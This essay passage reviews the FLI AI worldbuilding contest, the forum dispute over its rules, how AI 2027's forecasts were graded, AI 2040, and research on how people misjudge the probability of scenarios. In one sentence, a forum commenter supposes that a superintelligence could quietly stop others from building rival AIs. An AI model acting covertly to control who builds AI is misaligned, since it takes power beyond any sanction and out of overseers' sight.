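In the other two top worlds, people also act on warnings before it is too late, though in different ways. A reader's unsigned notes, hosted by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, summarise all three worlds. In "To Light", researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities and use the results to win support for a slowdown, and an international body then oversees the deployment of strong AI. This depends less on luck than Wagner's crisis, a near-war that happened to be harmless, because people can choose to run tests. The Future of Life Institute also describes a pill in this world, designed by AI, that wipes out most diseases and greatly extends life. Society splits between those who take it and those who refuse.

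Seven researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Centre for the Future of Intelligence created "Core Central". CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which calls the entry "Meraki", describes a supercomputer beneath Antarctica that directs a hierarchy of regional systems, which handle much of the world's administration. People seldom deal with these systems directly and instead talk to Avatars, friendlier AI systems that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A UN agency founded by an AI system employs humans and Avatars to check that the central system takes account of many cultures' values. In this world, safety depends on a large increase in alignment funding from the late 2020s.

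Wagner's team wanted to improve human decisions before AGI arrived, whereas in the Cambridge team's world AGI runs much of the administration. The US, the EU and China all rely on that one system, so it is hard to see how a meaningful balance of power remains between them. The arrangement is also hard to picture, and the reader whose notes BlueDot Impact hosts eventually gave up trying to understand what the Core was.

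### The first years against the record

The institute told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction, so a wrong date doesn't count against an entry. The early years an entry describes can still show how well some of its assumptions have held up.

China's premier did announce a national "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, but it was mainly meant to spread AI through industry, whereas Wagner's campaign concerns local administration. Futrelle (2026) reports in *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* that monthly trading on prediction markets passed $20 billion in January 2026, up from $1.2 billion in early 2025. People use the markets largely to gamble on subjects such as sports results and the guest lists of celebrity weddings. Wagner's team had expected governments to use prediction markets to govern, but Goodell Ugalde, in *How Markets Price Reality*, treats them as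 a new governance problem for public institutions.

The team also gave a role to charter cities with their own regulations and named Próspera in Honduras. In April 2022, within days of the contest deadline, the Honduran congress voted to repeal the law that allowed Próspera.

Another entrant, David Wood, did better with one event. His *A year by year timeline to 2045* (2022), submitted on 11 April, has a major stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed value) collapsing in 2022 and causing wider damage than people expected. TerraUSD collapsed the following month. This is a good match, but the rules called for two events a year from each of 144 teams, or nearly 300 for 2022 alone, so some were bound to come true.

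### The dispute over the ground rules

When the institute announced the contest on the EA Forum, several readers objected that no plausible world could satisfy its rules. They expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee the result. They therefore thought a world could not have AGI for five years and still have a recognisable balance of power. The most persistent critic, who used the name Czynski, argued that the rules excluded even a slow takeoff, in which progress accelerates gradually once AI begins to improve itself, and so required "no takeoff at all".

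A commenter named Rohin replied that the story could take place five years after AGI and still come before the upheaval. In one influential definition of slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means average growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and "AGI" means the AI in use at that moment, four years of the slow doubling remain. The two-year doubling follows, so more than six years pass between AGI and a singularity.

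Czynski replied that growth on that scale would itself disrupt geopolitics. This seems right, so Rohin successfully defended only one of the two rules. He showed that AGI, at least on a generous definition, could exist for five years without a singularity, but not that the great powers would keep their balance in the meantime.

One of the organisers also replied, calling the scenario "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting" and saying that the institute had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time, without claiming that this was the most likely outcome. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance that more than five years would separate AGI from superintelligence. Later exercises could use more radical assumptions. The reply is a fair defence of a thought experiment, although it is odd to hold geopolitics constant when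 entrants must explain how AGI affects it.

Other commenters looked for worlds that would technically satisfy the rules. One, kokotajlod, asked whether AGI could hold all the real power and delegate decisions to the US, the EU and China because people liked having them around. Another imagined ordering a perfectly obedient superintelligence to give humanity 15% annual growth and keep the peace. Czynski objected that somebody else would soon build a less restrained one, but a third commenter thought the first system could quietly prevent this. The three powers would then be in balance only because a machine kept them that way, much like in "Core Central". The Nairobi team chose a simpler solution and made its AGIs so human that they were less likely to disrupt the world.

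Kokotajlod objected that requiring a happy ending would distort the story leading up to it. Whether the future goes well depends partly on facts nobody can choose, such as how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and whether a clear warning comes first. Writers who needed a good outcome would set these facts to "easy mode", and anyone who based policy on their stories would be preparing for the wrong world.

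Kokotajlod compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would invent a virus that spread less easily, masks that worked better and a public that followed every rule. A government guided by their stories might impose lockdowns strict enough to damage the economy but too weak to stop the disease. Kokotajlod still wanted optimistic stories, but ones that kept the background facts realistic and described actions that would lead to a good result, however difficult those actions might be. The organiser agreed that success through agency was more interesting than success through luck, and said the institute would consider changing the rules to emphasise agency.

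The entries suggest that the objection was sound. Wagner, by then a finalist, returned to the discussion and admitted that his own easy mode was to make the adoption of prediction markets look effortless. The crisis of 2038 could also count, since kokotajlod had listed that kind of warning among the things nobody controls. Wagner also said that many of the other entries were surprisingly gloomy about corporations and the climate, while the entrants often did not realise that alignment was difficult. On the Future of Life Institute podcast about the winners, a maker of the third-place world, "Hall of Mirrors", called it "extremely contrived" that people in his story handle such fast-moving AGI well enough to survive.

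Czynski objected more broadly that fiction is bad evidence for policy and that the contest would produce propaganda. Czynski argued that a truly good future would frighten people today, as the present would have frightened Benjamin Franklin, so a reassuring depiction must be false. A commenter with no connection to the institute replied that an unlikely story can still describe a goal, giving the example of a company's business plan for reaching Mars, from which engineers learn what to build first. The commenter conceded that a story about a one-in-100,000 outcome could mislead readers into thinking it probable.

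The AI assistants from the 2019 meeting show how a story can help without being evidence. People can debate on the merits whether an AI assistant should have a duty of loyalty to its user, regardless of how likely the imagined world was. The case for the Delhi Accords, by contrast, depends on governments that have already become wise and a crisis that has already frightened them. A policymaker who borrowed the treaty without those conditions would have little reason to expect it to work.

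Wagner warned readers not to treat any entry as a sign that alignment would work itself out. Another finalist thought it irresponsible to raise doubts and some of the worst risks in "outward-facing media", and published *Appendix to a safe path* to discuss them. The contest entry alone therefore gave a more hopeful picture.

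## Imagined AI futures after the contest, 2022 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute was already looking for more hopeful futures when it announced the winners. In June 2022 Aguirre joined a panel called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias", hosted by Hollywood, Health and Society, a USC programme that puts screenwriters in touch with experts. The programme then opened the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with the institute and the Writers Guild of America East. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, entrants had to write a television pilot set in a future that most people would like to live in and that the world could reach from here, and the script had to explain how that future came about. Jones calls this a follow-up to the worldbuilding contest, but writers brought their own worlds and did not have to adapt a winning one.

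The Future of Life Institute returned to the winning worlds in 2023 with a podcast series, *Imagine a World*. Guillaume Riesen interviewed the makers of eight worlds, and the last episode came out on 17 October. The institute wanted listeners to consider whether they would like to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. It said it did not endorse any of the ideas.

Both projects fit the institute's aims of encouraging hopeful thinking and improving its messaging. The podcast may also have helped the institute find collaborators, since it invited listeners to write in if they wanted to work with the teams. The contest was also meant to find policy ideas, but no law, policy proposal or funded project appears to trace back to a particular entry. By contrast, Aguirre could name an idea and two papers that came out of the 2019 meeting. Somebody at the institute may have picked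 up an idea from an entry without recording where it came from, so the lack of a traceable result is weak evidence that the entries had no influence.

### What the makers thought afterwards

The dispute over the ground rules helped to produce the winning entry, Mako Yass's "To Light". In an *Imagine* interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yass said he entered mainly because other people were explaining how impossible the task was. He thought they had a good point but saw holes in it. He later found that worldbuilding "did turn out to be really useful" because it makes ambitious projects feel real and possible, so people may then try to build them.

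Yass acknowledged that he had no concrete idea how "tempering", which gives people in his world new mental powers, would work. His stories dwell on the people who refuse the life-extending pill, because that is where the conflict is. He told Riesen that very few people in his world probably live that way, and he regretted never having communicated this. A reader could finish "To Light" understanding the conflict without realizing how rare refusal probably is.

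The seven makers of "Core Central" first worked on separate parts and then had to make them fit. Henry Shevlin, one of the seven, told the Future of Life Institute that this made the world "feel more realistic", since there was no single clean story. He has a point, because many people shape real history too. But adding side plots can make a world feel more realistic while making it less likely, since each plot is one more thing that would have to happen.

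Michael Vassar, who led the team behind "Hall of Mirrors", was the most critical of his own work. His world contains one true AGI, which its makers quarantine so tightly that they monitor even the people who listen to its music. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that he expected humanity to survive because AGI would probably arrive much more slowly than the contest's dates allowed. At the story's pace, he thought, its characters would have no more than "a fraction of a percent chance of survival" without their "extremely contrived" caution.

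He also left out an event he considered realistic because a teammate thought it too controversial. In an early version, the Democratic establishment let a flagrant election fraud make the comedian Jon Stewart president in 2032. Teams that wanted to win had reason to choose events that judges would accept, which are not always the most likely ones. Vassar still valued the exercise because it showed that a serious attempt at a realistic and optimistic future was possible. He said it had made some of his thinking more concrete, though his basic view of where things were heading had hardly changed in years.

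### AI 2027, a scenario with a score

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting as kokotajlod, had complained in 2022 that a compulsory happy ending would push writers into "easy mode". Three years later he published a scenario with no compulsory ending. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they were aiming for "predictive accuracy" and not recommending anything. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. Unlike entrants in the 2022 contest, who had to find a path to a required ending, they started from the present and followed what seemed most likely. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

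Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. Many took the title as a date for AGI, and the team added a clarifying note in November 2025. They had thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still put more than half of the probability on later years.

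The scenario made dated, numerical predictions, so its writers could check them against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months in reality. Results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was predicted to be $18 billion and came to about $20 billion.

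The total depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing too much weight, so they averaged over categories instead. In July 2026 they updated the headline figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. In *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside reader sorted 53 predictions by status after the first year. Of these, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. The other 22 were either "emerging" or not yet testable, so the record looks better or worse depending on how they are counted.

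In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. In the latest comparison with the scenario, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%, so the scenario written in 2025 did better on this point than the newer model. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that outperform the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

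Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks people infer too much from it. Faster AI research shows that AI can help automate AI research. In the scenario's next step, automated researchers soon produce systems better than the top experts at nearly everything, but this might require data from other fields that is slow to collect. The accuracy of the scenario's early predictions is therefore weak evidence for a later prediction that faces a different bottleneck.

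A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the related point that benchmarks and revenue are easy to grade, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. In the story, everyone's survival depends on whether that claim is true.

### Smaller futures, and help from language models

Design fiction has continued to produce much simpler worlds. For *Generative AI and News Consumption*, Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025) held two workshops where researchers thought up AI news services. Kiskola turned the ideas into twelve short illustrated fictions, and the team kept six. In one, a man comes home while his partner is watching the news, and the television detects him and blends his preferences with hers. The artificial newsreader has a face and voice chosen to please them both. When either watches alone, the newsreader and the topics change.

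The team then showed the six fictions to experts in journalism, media and technology, who worried that neither consumers nor AI would balance engagement with truth, and that people would lose a shared understanding of events. "Hall of Mirrors" has the same problem on the scale of civilisations, with populations living in separate media bubbles. The living-room scenario is easier to argue about because a newspaper could decide next month whether to offer such a service, and that decision doesn't depend on a treaty or a date for AGI.

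Kiskola and colleagues also used ChatGPT to refine the stories and keep them consistent. This saves work, but it may remove some of the benefit of worldbuilding. People learn about their assumptions by finding contradictions themselves, and they may never notice the ones a language model repairs.

An earlier experiment with a much weaker model had a comparison group, which is rare in this field. Wu, Yu and An (2022), in *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond*, asked Chinese students to write about work in 2040. Twenty students fed their opening to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and built plots from its five replies, while another 25 wrote unaided. The researchers concluded that the messy, unexpected replies could make the writing richer and more creative. But the students were not randomly assigned. Those in the AI group had volunteered and already had a private way around China's block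 on Google, and such students may be more adventurous writers anyway. The researchers also rated the quality of the fiction, not how well the students thought about the future.

### Forty-six events

A contest timeline needed at least two events a year. Over 23 years that makes 46. Suppose that each event has a 90% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is generous, since few people could name 46 events of any interest about which they were so sure. The chance that the whole timeline comes true is 0.9 multiplied by itself 46 times:

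0.9^46 ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8%.

Each event would need a probability of about 98.5% for the whole timeline to have an even chance of happening. Support between the events does not raise the timeline's probability, because the 90% already takes the earlier events into account.

The calculation applies to the exact timeline. A general claim, such as that an international agreement keeps AGI under control, could come true in thousands of ways, so it could be fairly likely even though every detailed account of it is very unlikely. Readers may mistakenly apply their confidence in the general claim to the particular story, or the other way round.

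Psychologists have good evidence that people make this kind of mistake. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

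Another of their experiments is closer to worldbuilding. In 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, and apparently they had not thought of enough reasons by themselves.

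Contest timelines supply reasons of this kind throughout. In "Peace Through Prophecy", the near-war of 2038 makes the Delhi Accords of 2040 much easier to believe. But a world with both events is less probable than a world with the Accords, however they come about.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the mistake less often when asked how many individuals out of a hundred fitted each description, so the mistake depends partly on how the question is worded. The analysts they tested read only a sentence rather than a description of a whole imagined world. Nobody appears to have measured how a contest entry, or *AI 2027*, changes what its readers think probable. The nearest attempt is in the British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which includes a study of how the public perceived five AI scenarios but did not test whether reading them changed anyone's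 estimates.

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' forecasts, tested scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts for the probabilities of a few broad outcomes for Canada and Japan. The experts then worked through more detailed scenarios that led to each outcome and judged the probabilities again. After this exercise, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

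In an invented example of the pattern Tetlock found, an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of holding together and a 30% chance of breaking up. She then pictures three ways it might break up and gives each a 20% chance, and three ways it might hold together and gives each 30%. Her total is now 150%, because each time a new route impressed her, she forgot to lower the chances of the others. The exercise did the most harm to open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, who were otherwise Tetlock's better forecasters. It may also have alerted them to futures they had neglected, but probabilities that total more than 100% are still wrong.

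This complicates the usual advice to write several scenarios. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on a first estimate and never revise it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, accordingly offers five scenarios in *The future of AI*, chosen to be thought-provoking as well as plausible. Someone who reads all five is less likely to fix on one, but if they respond as Tetlock's experts did, they may overestimate the probability of every scenario. A simple precaution would be to have readers write down a probability for each outcome, including "none of these", so that the total is 100%.

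### When a world need not be probable

Worldbuilders usually respond that they are not predicting anything. Whether that is a good answer depends on how someone wants to use the imagined world.

It is a good answer for a government testing its policies. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five contrasting futures and leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see how it would fare. A policy that fails badly in one of the five has a weakness worth knowing about, even if that future has only a 5% chance of happening. But officials need probabilities to decide how much money to spend on fixing the weakness.

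An imagined future can also be useful for proposing a goal. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a positive counterpart to its earlier *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* describes a 2029 deal between the US and China to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in this story, while other countries behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart it. This is close to what Kokotajlo had asked of the contest, which was success through effort rather than luck.

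The AI Futures Project also defends the amount of detail. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A policy paper can leave a treaty's enforcement vague, but a story has to show someone letting an inspector into a particular data centre despite wanting to keep her out. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) adds that rival plans are hard to judge because nobody has worked through them in this way.

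Critics of *AI 2040* have shown that the check works. Larsen reports Tom Davidson's objection that the plan lets the world accumulate a huge stock of computing power while forbidding its use for the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, companies could redirect all of it to that research at once. Davidson calls this "dry tinder", and Larsen suggests writing a version that limits the hardware instead. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a member of the team conceded that the plan leaves governments to settle much of its international regulation case by case, and invited the critic to propose something better. Both gaps would have been harder to find in a general call for cooperation.

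If capable people try hard and cannot write a plausible story in which a policy succeeds, that counts against the policy. A plausible story is only weak evidence for the policy, however, because skilled writers can invent a path between almost any two situations, as Zaidi did between the present and *Brave New World*.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced *AI 2040* as what should happen rather than what will, "though we think it's plausible enough to aim for". That last clause is a claim about probability, and a reader may ask for the reasons behind it. The relevant probability is the chance of success if people seriously try, which may be much higher than the chance that the story simply comes true. If even that chance is negligible, the effort would be better spent on another plan.

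The team is careful about another distinction that the contest left vague. They recommend the deal without expecting it, but they present its later effects as predictions. The disclaimer "this is not a prediction" therefore applies to the claim that Washington and Beijing sign, but not to the claim that the world is safer afterward. A government would want to know whether the second claim is true before acting on the plan. That claim is also much harder to score than *AI 2027*, since no one can compare the predicted effects with the real ones unless the two governments make something like the deal.

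The defence is weakest for stories meant to give hope. Yass wanted to make a good future feel possible, and the institute wanted the same from the contest. If a story is meant to make readers more confident, it is fair to ask whether that confidence is justified. "Digital Nations", the Nairobi team's entry, imagined countries that exist online. A few months later, Tuvalu announced that it would go virtual because of rising seas, and the Future of Life Institute presented the coincidence as "showing how rapidly ideas that seem 'out there' can become reality". That treats the entry as evidence about the future, but the Tuvalu match, like David Wood's stablecoin, was one correct guess among a great many.
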